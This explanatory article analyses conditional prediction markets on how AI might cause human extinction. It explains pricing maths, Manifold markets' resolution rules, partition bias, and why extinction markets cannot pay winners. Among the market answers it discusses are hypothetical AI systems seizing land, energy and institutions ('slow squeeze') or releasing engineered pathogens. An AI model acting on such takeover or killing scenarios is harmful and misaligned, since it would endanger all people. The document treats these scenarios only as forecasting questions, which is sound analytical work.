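# Conditional prediction markets on how AI might cause human extinction

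## What is a conditional prediction market on an AI extinction pathway?

A conditional prediction market on an AI extinction pathway is a market in which people trade on how artificial intelligence would cause human extinction if it did. Some AI researchers think advanced AI systems could cause human extinction through misuse or loss of human control, but they disagree about the mechanism, or pathway. One possible pathway is an engineered pandemic, in which AI designs a pathogen, or several at once, that kills everyone. Another is gradual resource monopolisation, or a "slow squeeze", in which AI systems take over the land, energy, money and institutions that humans need to live. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", that includes both answers.

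In such a market, a price of 30% on "engineered pandemic" means traders think that if AI causes human extinction, there is about a 30% chance that a designed pathogen will be involved. The probability of one pathway, given that AI causes extinction, is the pathway share. It does not measure how likely AI is to cause extinction.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Strictly, extinction means that no humans are left, but forecasting questions often count a world population below 5,000 as extinction. This threshold has some basis in biology, since published estimates of the smallest population that can sustain a species in the wild have a median of roughly 4,200 across species. However, a small group of surviving humans might withstand the inbreeding if they could edit their own DNA.

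A catastrophe is much less severe than extinction. Several forecasting studies define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A disaster that killed 850 million people in that time would qualify, and over seven billion people would still be alive.

Readers of risk estimates easily miss the difference between extinction and lesser catastrophes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about threats to humanity's survival. Some concerned extinction, some concerned a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and others specified no level of severity. The difference matters for pathways because a pathway's share of catastrophes may not resemble its share of extinctions. It is far easier for a pathogen to kill one person in ten than to reach every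 island and bunker. A gradual path to extinction, on the other hand, might kill rather few people in any five-year period until it was nearly complete.

### A price that works as a probability

A conditional market is a variation on an ordinary prediction market, in which a share pays a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2026) gives the example of a market on whether the US Federal Reserve will lower interest rates before the end of the year, with "Yes" and "No" shares that cost between 1 and 99 cents.

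Suppose a "Yes" share costs 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a cut at 70% expects an average payout of 70 cents, a gain of 10 cents. A trader who puts it at 50% expects the same gain from buying "No" at 40 cents. Purchases of "Yes" push its price up and purchases of "No" push it down, until the two sides balance. In *Prediction Markets*, an overview of the field, the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) therefore interpret the price as the market's estimate of the event's probability. They add that traders must be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff, and consider this reasonable for small stakes. The assumption fails when the event itself changes what money is worth to the trader. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings.

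A second difficulty would remain even if every trader were risk-neutral. Traders hold different opinions, and a single price cannot show how those opinions are spread. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) showed that the price then only narrows the traders' average belief to an interval centered on the price. Suppose every trader stakes the same amount and the price settles at 40 cents. Each pair of shares takes 40 cents from a "Yes" buyer and 60 cents from a "No" buyer, so 40% of the traders must be on the "Yes" side. Their estimates may lie anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the other traders' anywhere from 0% to 40%. The average belief could therefore be as low as 16% or as high as 64%.

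Those limits require an unusual mix of traders, however. To reach 16%, more than half of them would have to think the event impossible. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a reply to Manski, found that under a broad class of models prices usually stay close to the average belief. So the ordinary reading is a fair approximation, but it is less accurate when opinion is polarised, as it is on AI risk. When the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from AI, the middle half of the answers at one point ranged from 15% to 75%.

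Every trade also needs someone on the other side, and small markets often don't have anyone. Manifold therefore uses an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of shares, always quotes a price, and raises the price of whichever share people buy. The bigger the pool, the more a trader has to spend to move the price. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* calls the capital in the pool "liquidity".

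Manifold runs on play money. It does not convert its currency, mana (written Ṁ), into cash, and its users compete for prestige and the satisfaction of being right. Real-money trading has meanwhile become a large business. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) cites a report by the broker Robinhood that it traded over 12 billion event contracts in 2025. The early evidence that Wolfers and Zitzewitz collected does not settle whether real money produces better forecasts. Over the 2003 season of American professional football, real-money and play-money prices were about equally accurate. But in August 2003, real-money exchanges had George W. Bush as a 67% favourite for re-election while a play-money exchange had him at even odds, and no trader could profit from the gap by buying on one and selling on the other. Football also supplies results every week, so bad forecasters soon run out of play money and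 lose their influence on the price, whereas a market on extinction has no such weekly results.

### The contract with a refund

A conditional market works like an ordinary one, except that if the condition fails, the market is void and traders get their stakes back. Suppose a trader buys the "engineered pandemic" share at a price *p*. The trader receives 1 if AI causes extinction through an engineered pandemic, 0 if AI causes extinction in some other way, and *p* if AI does not cause extinction.

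The fair price follows in a few lines. Write E for "AI causes extinction" and A for "the pathway is the one named on the share". The buyer gains 1 − *p* when both E and A are true, loses *p* when E is true and A is false, and breaks even otherwise:

expected gain = P(A and E) × (1 − *p*) − P(not A and E) × *p* = P(A and E) − *p* × P(E)

The price is fair when the expected gain is zero, that is, when

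*p* = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(A | E)

The right-hand side is the pathway share, the probability of the pathway given AI extinction. The derivation assumes that the market pays every winner, which isolates the effect of the refund. Because the winners in this market would be dead, this assumption will have to be dropped later.

The expected gain can also be written as P(E) × [P(A | E) − *p*]. Whether a share is underpriced or overpriced depends only on the term in brackets, so a trader can judge the price without estimating how likely extinction is. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) makes the same point about an election in Maine. Someone who bets that the Democrats will win if their candidate Graham Platner drops out, with a refund if he stays, doesn't need a view on whether he will drop out. But the size of the expected gain also depends on P(E). If the chance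 of extinction is 5% and a share is underpriced by ten cents, a buyer can expect to make half a cent. Even if payment were guaranteed, traders would have little reason to correct a wrong price, and they would have to leave their stake in the market while they waited.

The refund clause comes from an older idea, the called-off bet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using such bets to advise voters and governments. His example was a bet on whether the United States would go to war, called off unless Bill Clinton won re-election. The price would estimate the probability of war if Clinton won. A second bet, called off if Clinton won, would estimate the probability of war if he lost. Hanson set out the idea in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and soon called its use in government "futarchy", as *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recounts.

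He also described a version without refunds, which is easier to follow. One asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not war follows. People trade the first for the second. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, so nobody gains or loses from the trade, just as with a refund. The exchange rate is the conditional probability of war if Clinton wins. For extinction, the two assets would be "AI extinction by engineered pandemic" and "AI extinction by any means". If the first traded at 1.5 cents and the second at 5 cents, the pathway share would be 30%.

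Hanson's decision markets compare two conditions to estimate what a choice would cause. Their prices can mislead because the decision may itself reveal information. If a government moves troops only when secret reports point to war, then war is more likely given a troop movement, even if troop movements prevent wars. Hanson calls this decision selection bias. A pathway market avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate the effect of a choice. Its prices show only how probability is divided among the answers, given that extinction occurs.

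### Three quantities that people confuse

P(E) is the probability that AI causes human extinction. The conditional market prices the pathway share, P(A | E), which is the probability that extinction happens by pathway A if AI causes it. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability, P(A and E), that AI causes extinction and does so by that pathway. In an invented example, two people agree that the pathway shares are 40%, 30% and 30% but disagree about the overall risk.

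| Pathway | Pathway share | Joint probability if AI extinction has a 5% chance | Joint probability if AI extinction has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual resource monopolisation | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| All other pathways | 30% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Both people would accept the same market prices, even though one thinks extinction is ten times more likely than the other does. A price of 40%, or even 90%, does not measure how likely extinction is.

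Price changes can be misread in the same way, because a pathway's price can rise without the pathway becoming more likely. Suppose that, starting from the 5% case, a new defence made extinction by engineered pandemic impossible and changed nothing else. Total risk would fall from 5% to 3.5%. The price of gradual resource monopolisation would rise from 40% to 57%, because its unchanged 2% would be a larger share of a smaller total.

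A market from the 2004 US presidential election shows how far apart joint and conditional figures can be. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report prices for contracts that paid a cent for every percentage point of the vote the Democrats won if a named candidate was the nominee, and paid nothing, with no refund, if he wasn't. Their prices therefore mixed a candidate's strength with his chance of being nominated. John Kerry's contract cost 34.4 cents and John Edwards's only 8.2, but related prices put Kerry's chance of nomination at 68.6% and Edwards's at 14.8%. Dividing each contract's price by the candidate's chance of nomination gives an expected vote share of 50.1% for Kerry and 55.4% for Edwards, so the stronger candidate had the cheaper contract. With a refund clause, traders would have priced these expected vote shares directly.

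Trading the conditional figure directly may also avoid a weakness of prediction markets, which tend to overprice unlikely events. In July 2003, traders on the Tradesports exchange were bidding $5 for a contract that would pay $100 if the main US share index fell below 600 by the end of the year. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated from stock option prices that the contract was worth about $1. That error of about four percentage points would be larger than a joint probability of 1.5%, but small relative to a pathway share of 30%. The benefit is smaller for rare pathways, whose shares may be only a few per cent.

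### What the shares are for

People want pathway shares mainly to decide where to put effort. Vaccines and synthetic DNA screening would help against an engineered pandemic but do almost nothing about AI systems that gradually acquire the world's farmland. Beard and colleagues argue that anyone who has to prioritise research projects and defences, or trade one risk against another, needs numerical estimates of the risks.

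Conditional questions also help locate disagreements. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on eliciting forecasts from experts, places emerging technologies among the hardest subjects to predict because experts dispute the causal mechanisms as well as the probabilities. It proposes splitting one large question into conditional parts to see where two people's answers diverge. Two people who both put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% may fear entirely different events, which a single figure for total risk would not reveal.

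Splitting a question does not make the parts easier to answer, though. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a global pandemic. Each is the chance of a laboratory infection multiplied by the chance that it would escape control, yet the two differ by a factor of more than ten million.

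## How are such markets built, and what do the existing ones show?

Ihor Kendiukhov, who created the pathway market on Manifold, reported in a 2026 post that gradual resource monopolisation was the leading answer, followed by engineered pandemic. He gave no percentages, so the size of the lead is unclear. He called this the most active of his markets on AI doom, but warned that many of the markets on his list were not liquid, so a small bet could change the order.

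The order also depends on the creator's decisions before trading starts: which answers to list, whether two of them can win together, and what to do when an extinction fits several descriptions. Kendiukhov's post doesn't include the pathway market's rules, but he wrote detailed rules for a companion market, which raises many of the same problems.

### Rules for assigning responsibility

In the companion market, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, people bet on who will have developed the AI. The thirteen answers are eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and five broader groups, such as a government or military laboratory. The market resolves to the organisation whose system was most causally responsible for the extinction, and further rules cover four situations in which that would be unclear.

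Responsibility goes to whoever built the last human-designed system in the causal chain. If company A builds an AI that designs a successor without human help, and the successor kills everyone, the answer is company A. If company B had modified company A's model, and B's version had caused the extinction, the answer would be company B. When several AI systems jointly cause extinction, every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor counts. If people use an AI as a tool to kill everyone, the organisation that built the AI is still responsible, unless the AI played only a trivial role.

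These rules settle many questions in advance, but they sometimes conflict. Suppose a terrorist group modifies a freely available model and uses it to design a pathogen. The group counts if it is treated as the maker of the final version, but not if it is treated as a user of the AI. One of the thirteen answers, a project by a terrorist or rogue actor using open-source tools, would fit the group, but the rules don't specify how much modification turns a user into a developer. The list also contains both "Open-source community" and "A decentralized/open-source collaborative effort", and it is hard to think of a case that would clearly fit only one.

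### Prices that add up to 365%

By May 2026 nine people had traded in the companion market. Anthropic stood at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google at 35%, while Microsoft was lowest at 15%. The thirteen prices add up to 365%. They can total more than 100% because many answers can resolve YES, as Kendiukhov confirmed when a user asked him. Each answer is in effect a separate yes/no question about whether that organisation will be among those responsible if AI wipes out humanity.

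The total does have a meaning. Let *X*ᵢ equal 1 if answer *i* resolves YES and 0 if it does not. The average value of *X*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*, and averages add up whether or not the answers overlap. With E again standing for "AI causes human extinction":

expected number of YES answers = P(A₁ | E) + P(A₂ | E) + … + P(A₁₃ | E) = 3.65

Taken literally, the prices imply that three or four answers would be correct on average. That seems high, given that the rules require each system to have been necessary, and thin trading is a more likely explanation. Several answers could be correct, however, if systems from different companies competed for land and energy and together crowded humans out.

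Trading in the Manifold market was thin. In April 2026 it had eight traders, and OpenAI stood at 24%. Seven of the thirteen answers stood at exactly 28%, which looks more like a few bets of equal size than seven separate judgements. A month later, the market had nine traders, OpenAI's price had doubled, and four other prices had fallen by five to eight points. Total trading volume had risen by only Ṁ50, to Ṁ496. A new user starts with Ṁ1,000.

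The price of each overlapping answer is a conditional probability, so a reader can compare Anthropic's price with Microsoft's. But the prices aren't shares of one whole, and dividing them all by 3.65 to bring the total down to 100% would give Anthropic a meaningless 15%. For example, if two laboratories were certain to be responsible together, each answer should trade at 100%. Dividing by two would give each laboratory 50%, even though both were certain to be responsible.

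Overlapping answers suit questions where several things can be true at once. Another of Kendiukhov's markets, which he describes as rather non-serious, lists possible properties of the AI that wipes out humanity. He infers from it that traders don't think AI systems would have to build successors that work without deep learning, the method behind today's systems, before they could gain a large enough advantage.

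### Lists without overlaps or gaps

If a creator wants prices that divide up a whole, the answers must exclude one another and cover every possibility. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), a paper on how prediction platforms describe the same event in different ways, supplies the notation for a precise test. Take the set Ω of all the most detailed outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. For each answer *m*, let *f*(*m*) be the set of outcomes in which that answer resolves YES. The answers form a partition, meaning a division without overlaps or gaps, when

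*f*(*m*ᵢ) ∩ *f*(*m*ⱼ) = ∅ for any two different answers, and *f*(*m*₁) ∪ … ∪ *f*(*m*ₙ) = Ω

When exactly one answer will win, traders have a reason to keep the prices of all the answers adding up to $1, or 100%, so long as winners get paid. If one share of every answer costs $1.10 in total, a trader can sell the full set at that price and later pay out exactly $1. If the set costs 90 cents, a trader can buy it and later collect $1.

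Answers that name different pathways to extinction can overlap. An AI can monopolise resources and also release a pathogen, so the market needs a rule to separate the two. It is just as easy to leave a pathway out. In Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, a user asked for an "Other" answer. The creator replied that the list didn't have to be all-encompassing, that this type of market wouldn't accept new answers anyway, and that a change of title might help. An extinction market needs a catch-all more than that market did, because an AI more capable than any human might use a method nobody has thought of.

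The meaning of "other" depends on which other outcomes a market lists. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* points out that one platform may list each outcome separately while another puts all the unlikely ones into a single contract. Two markets could therefore both price "other" at 20% even though it covers different outcomes in each.

The meaning of a catch-all answer can change during trading. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on why things might go well once AI matches human abilities in all areas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks such systems will probably kill everyone, created the market, and 559 people have traded in it. Its catch-all answer is a wonderful outcome that no listed option describes well, with a warning that its meaning may change if someone adds options. Suppose a trader buys the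 catch-all because she expects one particular unlisted outcome. If someone later adds that outcome as a separate answer, her shares no longer cover it unless the platform compensates her.

Open lists, where users write the answers, are instead vulnerable to self-promotion. In another version of the question on Manifold, the leading answer, at 15%, was "We create a truth economy", with a link to a market by a user called Krantz. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second at 14%. A fixed list prevents this but limits the market to the answers its creator thought of.

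Markets also differ in whether traders can bet against an answer. One duplicate of Yudkowsky's market on Manifold exists only to allow this. Where it isn't allowed, a trader who thinks one answer is overpriced has to buy all the others.

### When two pathways cause one extinction

A mixed case is a good test of any set of rules. Suppose that over twenty years AI systems gain control of most of the world's energy and farmland. People depend on them for food and electricity, and many hospitals and laboratories close. The AI systems then release a pathogen, and everyone dies.

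A market with exclusive answers can credit only one cause, whereas a death certificate can record both an immediate and an underlying cause. Under an immediate-cause rule, the correct answer is engineered pandemic, because the pathogen killed the last people. Under an underlying-cause rule, it is gradual resource monopolisation, at least if a society with its own food and working hospitals would have survived the outbreak. If answers can overlap, both are correct. A creator could use the companion market's test of a necessary contributor, but whoever resolved the market would then have to know whether humans would have survived the pathogen if they had kept their farmland, and whether they would have survived the loss of farmland if there had been no pathogen.

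The choice of rule changes the prices even if traders' beliefs stay the same. Suppose traders give 20% to monopolisation alone, 20% to a pathogen alone, 20% to the mixed case and 40% to everything else.

| Rule for the mixed case | Gradual resource monopolisation | Engineered pandemic | Mixed case | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause wins | 20% | 40% | no such answer | 40% | 100% |
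| Underlying cause wins | 40% | 20% | no such answer | 40% | 100% |
| Both win | 40% | 40% | no such answer | 40% | 120% |
| Mixed case has its own answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

The same beliefs put the pandemic ahead, behind or level, depending on the rule. So the order Kendiukhov reported is weak evidence that traders expect starvation and dispossession rather than disease. Some may have bought "slow squeeze" because they expect AI systems to gain control of resources first and then kill by whatever means is convenient. Where the rules don't settle which answer is correct, traders also have to guess how the market's creator would decide, so the price reflects both that guess and their beliefs about AI.

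The market's creator also has to define what counts as AI killing everyone. If a cult did so with a pathogen it had used an AI to design, the companion market's rule on human use would count it, unless the AI's part was trivial. Excluding human attackers might remove much of the case for the engineered-pandemic answer, since deliberate misuse is one of the main reasons people worry about AI and pathogens. The price of every other pathway would then rise because of the exclusion alone.

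### Splitting an answer raises its total

Even when the listed answers cover every possibility without overlapping, prices depend on how finely the market's creator divides them. Splitting an answer in two tends to raise its combined probability, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probability estimates lean toward an equal split among the answers they see. They attribute this to people starting with an "ignorance prior", which gives each of N answers a probability of 1/N, and then adjusting too little for what they know.

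In one of the experiments, MBA students estimated how likely different business schools were to come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. One group divided the probability among five named schools and "none of the above", and the median estimate for Wharton was 30%. Another group divided it between Wharton and everything else, and the median estimate for Wharton was 60%. The "everything else" option named the same four rivals, so forgetting the rivals cannot explain the difference.

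*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence of this bias in all four kinds of market it examined, even though anyone who notices an inflated price can profit by correcting it.

In their laboratory experiment, 192 participants traded claims on future financial, sports and weather figures. The researchers divided the possible values of each figure into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group and the two highest for another. The Journalist's Resource, in its summary of the paper, gives the temperature in Münster as an example. Traders with separate claims paid on average 0.354 for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and 0.496 for anything higher, or 0.85 together. Traders with a single claim on everything above 20 degrees paid 0.707. The average price gap between split and merged intervals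 was 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

Those gaps are large. Each group traded three claims. If traders had known nothing and divided the probability equally among them, the merged interval would have been priced at one third and the two separate intervals at two thirds combined, a gap of 0.333. The finance gap was 80% of that.

A second experiment ran for several weeks in 2006, with 456 players betting on the American basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. In Caltech's account of the research, *Psychology Influences Markets*, one group could bet separately on the Miami Heat winning four to seven games and eight to eleven games, while another had a single bet covering four to eleven. Players' estimates for separate intervals added up to more than those for merged intervals, by a median of 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in football.

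The remaining evidence, from existing markets, is less direct because nobody assigned traders to different lists. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities. In horse races between 1992 and 2001, with 6.3 million starts, bettors rated outsiders more highly when fewer horses were running. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that another theory might explain any one of the four results but argue that no other theory explains them all.

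More recent work on individual judgement found a weaker and less regular effect. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four studies from 2003, using 603 American participants. The wording of each question suggested either a yes-or-no answer or a choice among many possibilities. In one task, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 70% when the wording suggested yes or no, and 50% when it suggested a field of ten. The effect also appeared in questions about the weather, but not reliably in a question about business.

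The bias also did not appear in the one task where participants chose between two options, one riskier than the other, instead of estimating a probability. About 21% took the riskier option under one wording and 24% under the other. This weakens the case for applying the finding to markets, where people also choose bets. However, Sonnemann and colleagues observed the bias in market prices in their experiments, which are closer to the markets considered here.

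The yes/no wording may help explain the 365% total. A trader with no idea who would be responsible might start each of the thirteen questions at 50%, for a total of 650%. If traders then lowered the prices too little, the total would still imply far more responsible organisations than is plausible.

In a pathway market, the bias could decide which answer ranks first. Suppose, for illustration, that each price is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on traders' considered beliefs and 30% on an equal division among the answers. This bias is fairly mild, since the same model needs a weight of about 45% on the equal division to reproduce the laboratory's weather gap. Suppose also that those beliefs are 30% for gradual resource monopolisation, 30% for an engineered pandemic and 40% for everything else. The market's creator then replaces the monopolisation answer with two that traders think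 equally likely, loss of land and energy, and loss of money and institutions.

| Pathway | Price with three answers | Price with four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual resource monopolisation | 31% | 36% (two answers at 18% each) |
| Engineered pandemic | 31% | 28.5% |
| Other | 38% | 35.5% |

Monopolisation's two halves together gain five points, but each now trades well below the pandemic, so monopolisation loses its place near the top of the list. A reader who looked only at the ranking would misjudge which pathway traders consider more likely. Kendiukhov's leading answer is broad, and some of its lead may come from covering many different events.

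Yudkowsky wrote fifteen stories of how AI might turn out well for his Manifold market. In the market's description, he warned traders that a long list makes a good outcome sound more likely without making it so. He also added an answer that mocks this error, which traders priced at 3%. A list of fifteen ways for AI to kill everyone could mislead traders about the overall risk in the same way.

No list of answers is neutral, so a careful creator could run two markets with different divisions and compare the totals. Traders could also remove the difference, because if the parts cost more in one market than the whole does in the other, they can profit by selling the parts and buying the whole. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* explains when such trades are safe, which requires the contracts to cover exactly the same outcomes. The laboratory groups could not trade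 with each other. Traders in a small play-money market could make these trades, but they have little reason to.

### Who decides, and when?

After an extinction, no person would be left to apply a market's rules, and an AI that had wiped out humanity would be the only candidate for the job. Kendiukhov links to a related market on whether such an AI would resolve the applicable markets correctly. The traders would be gone too, so a comment on his post calls extinction markets "mana-weighted polls".

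A market conditional on human survival can be settled because people will be alive to settle it. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* assumes that continued AI development leads to existential catastrophe by default, and lists four explanations for why it didn't. The answers are mutually exclusive, and their prices add up to 100%. The creator will choose the winning answer on December 30, 2035, using public evidence and expert consensus where possible. If humanity is extinct by then, the market is void.

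The market's creator has already had to rule on unclear cases. The table gives the Manifold prices in July 2025 and two months later, with the cases each answer covers after the rulings.

| Answer | July 2025 | September 2025 | When it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winter | 42% | 33% | No superintelligence exists and no significant political restraint is in place |
| Benign superintelligence | 30% | 27% | A superintelligence exists and humanity survives, even if many people have died |
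| Effective international moratorium | 15% | 17% | An enforced halt to frontier AI development appears to be working |
| Other | 13% | 23% | Survival has some other cause, such as a nuclear war that stopped AI progress |

The answers' titles are a poor guide to which answer wins. "AI winter" normally means a collapse of interest and progress, and the original rules describe one. But when a user asked what would happen if superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) had not arrived by 2035 but still seemed possible, the creator ruled that this would also count as AI winter. "AI winter" could therefore win after ten years of rapid progress without superintelligence, so its 33% is not a forecast that AI will stall.

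Another user asked about a clearly malign superintelligence that chose not to kill everyone. The creator replied that it counts as benign if people are still here. The user called this "an incredibly low bar" and bought Ṁ20 of YES. The creator's ruling conflicts with the written rules, which place a superintelligence that humans have contained, but not made benign, under "Other". People who bought shares before the ruling may have been betting on a different question from people who bought afterwards.

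This market can also face a mixed case, because its rules favour both the most salient immediate cause of survival and the cause that seems most decisive, and these may differ. Suppose a moratorium holds until 2033 and then collapses, just as investors lose interest in AI. The immediate cause of survival in 2035 would be the AI winter, but the moratorium might have been decisive. The creator would have to choose between them, though traders would be alive to dispute the choice.

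Traders in the 2035 market would also be alive to collect mana for being right in the only cases that affect its fair price, which gives them an ordinary reason to correct a wrong price. In the pathway market, every trader is dead in the cases that matter to the price. The incentive in the 2035 market is still small. Between July and September 2025, that market went from 27 traders to 28, and "Other" rose ten points with about Ṁ120 of new trading.

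Other markets also condition on survival, or on events that people will live to see, including one on Manifold that uses indicators from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Another Manifold market is about what probability it would have been right to assign, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. Its creator plans to settle it in 2100 by polling philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range forecasts) and any superintelligences that qualify as experts. The creator asks whoever is then in charge to run the poll as closely as possible to the original plan.

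The 2035 market can pay out because it is conditional on humanity surviving, but this means it estimates the probability of each reason for survival, not of each cause of extinction. Two people could agree on all four of its prices and still disagree about how AI would cause extinction, with one expecting an engineered pandemic and the other expecting humans to be slowly crowded out.

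## What does the price mean if extinction leaves nobody to pay?

The derivation of the pathway share assumed that every winner gets paid, but after an extinction no winner would be alive to collect. In a plain market on whether AI will wipe out humanity, traders seeking a profit therefore push the price towards zero, whatever the risk, while in a pathway market the profit motive gives them no reason to move the price in either direction.

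### What each share pays

In an invented example, a plain market on "Will AI wipe out humanity?" has YES at 5 cents and NO at 95 cents, and a pathway market has "engineered pandemic" at 30 cents and the bet against it at 70 cents.

| Share | Price | Humanity survives | AI causes extinction by engineered pandemic | AI causes extinction in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain market, YES | 5¢ | 0 | $1, but nobody can collect | $1, but nobody can collect |
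| Plain market, NO | 95¢ | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pathway market, YES on pandemic | 30¢ | 30¢ refund | $1, but nobody can collect | 0 |
| Pathway market, NO on pandemic | 70¢ | 70¢ refund | 0 | $1, but nobody can collect |

In the plain market, only NO can pay out. Suppose YES costs 5 cents and NO costs 95. A NO buyer makes 5 cents if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, she would not be alive to spend the money anyway. A YES buyer can't profit, because nobody will be alive to collect if he is right. Leaving aside the long wait for payment, traders who want a profit should keep buying NO until YES costs nothing, even if they think extinction is 90% likely. A price near zero would therefore not be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

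In the pathway market, survivors get their stake back whichever answer they bought, and the dead get nothing. With E for "AI causes human extinction" and A for the pathway named on the share, the expected gain from buying at price *p* was

P(A and E) × (1 − *p*) − P(not A and E) × *p*

Both terms describe worlds in which AI has killed everyone, so they are worth nothing to a trader who values money only while she is alive. Her expected gain is zero at every price. Even if she were certain that extinction would come by pathogen, or certain that it wouldn't, she would have no financial reason to move the pandemic price from 30 cents. Some designs try to restore the incentive by paying traders before the event.

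The looser definition of extinction, which allows up to 5,000 survivors, hardly solves this problem. A few winners might be alive, but they would need a working exchange and something to buy. Even in a lesser catastrophe, the value of a payout depends on what still functions. After a nuclear war, a dollar would be worth more in a country that had kept its government and shops than in a ruined city. Two traders who expected to live in those different places would pay different prices for the same share, even if they agreed on the chance of war. Gradual resource monopolisation could make human money worthless years before the last people died.

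The refund isn't certain either. According to Manifold, only its moderators and staff can void a market, and creators shouldn't rely on them to do it. The companion Manifold market on responsible organisations runs until 2100, and its rules don't cover what happens if humanity survives. If its creator resolved all thirteen answers NO in 2100, NO buyers would collect in full and YES buyers would lose their whole stake, so the market would in effect be thirteen ordinary extinction markets rather than a conditional one.

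### Events that people might survive

The chance of extinction also affects prices on events that would leave survivors. Let B be the event named on a share, and let X be human extinction, from any cause, before the market pays out. Suppose for now that extinction acts as a refund, so that the buyer breaks even if X happens. The buyer then gains 1 − *p* if B happens and humanity survives, and loses *p* if B doesn't happen and humanity survives:

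expected gain = P(B and no X) × (1 − *p*) − P(no B and no X) × *p* = P(B and no X) − *p* × P(no X)

Setting this to zero gives the break-even price:

*p* = P(B and no X) / P(no X) = P(B | no X)

By Bayes' theorem, this equals

P(B) × (1 − P(X | B)) / (1 − P(X))

The trader ignores the worlds in which everyone dies and prices the event as if survival were certain.

Suppose a share pays $1 if a fair die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a 1 causes human extinction. Then P(B) is 1/2, P(X) is 1/6, and P(X | B) is zero, because none of the winning rolls is fatal. The break-even price is 0.5 × 1 / (5/6), or 60 cents, because three of the five rolls that leave survivors win. A reader who took the price for the probability of rolling a 4, 5 or 6 would overestimate that probability by ten percentage points.

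The derivation is flawed because traders who die don't get their money back. A trader who would otherwise have kept the 60 cents in savings until after the roll loses nothing extra by dying, so the result holds for her. A trader who would have spent the money before the roll loses his stake if the die lands on 1. YES is worth 50 cents to him because it wins on three of the six possible rolls, and NO is worth 33 cents because it wins only on a 2 or a 3. He buys YES below 50 cents and buys NO only when YES costs more than 67 cents, so he doesn't trade between those prices. This 17-point gap equals the probability of extinction. If he could borrow the stake and repay it after the roll, the gap would close, because he wouldn't repay the loan if he died.

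Only the risk of extinction before the payout affects the price. A market on whether a company will release a certain AI system this year would pay its winners the following January, even if the system killed everyone in March. Most markets settle soon enough for the effect to be small. Under the formula, a 1% chance of extinction before payment can raise a price by only about 1%, for example from 50 cents to 50.5.

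It can lower a price much further when the event in question usually comes with extinction. Yudkowsky made this point about a Manifold market on mass deaths caused by AI before 2030. In most cases where AI kills that many people, he argued, it kills everyone, so traders are betting on the much narrower case in which half a billion people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement". Suppose the chance of mass death is 10% and in four cases out of five nobody survives. Extinction then has a probability of 8%, and the break-even price is

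0.10 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.022

A price of about 2% would correspond to a 10% chance of mass death. Yudkowsky added that a survivable catastrophe would most likely be a pandemic that someone made using an AI short of superintelligence. If he is right, markets on survivable catastrophes give extra weight to pathogens, because traders are more likely to survive and collect after a pandemic than after an attack by a superintelligence.

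The plain extinction market is the extreme case, because B and X are the same event and the probability of extinction given no extinction is zero.

### The cost of waiting

Traders also have to wait for their money. At a real interest rate of 3% a year, $1 returned in 2100 is worth about 11 cents in 2026 (1/1.03⁷⁴ ≈ 0.11). Someone who puts money into a pathway market that runs until 2100 therefore gives up about 89% of its value, even with a guaranteed refund. This fraction is the same for every answer, so the wait doesn't favour any pathway, but it gives anyone who trades for profit a good reason to stay away.

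In the plain market, the wait for payment widens the range of prices that profit-seeking traders will leave uncorrected. A NO share that pays $1 in 2100 is worth 11 cents today. A trader who wants a profit will buy it only for less than that, which requires YES to cost more than 89 cents. She won't buy YES at any price. If YES costs less than 89 cents, she does nothing, and the price stays wherever people with other motives have left it. The market could show a 40% risk of extinction even if every profit-seeker watching it put the risk at 1%, because none of them could make money by correcting it. With a deadline in 2030, NO would be worth 89 cents today, and the price of YES could sit anywhere from 0 to 11 cents.

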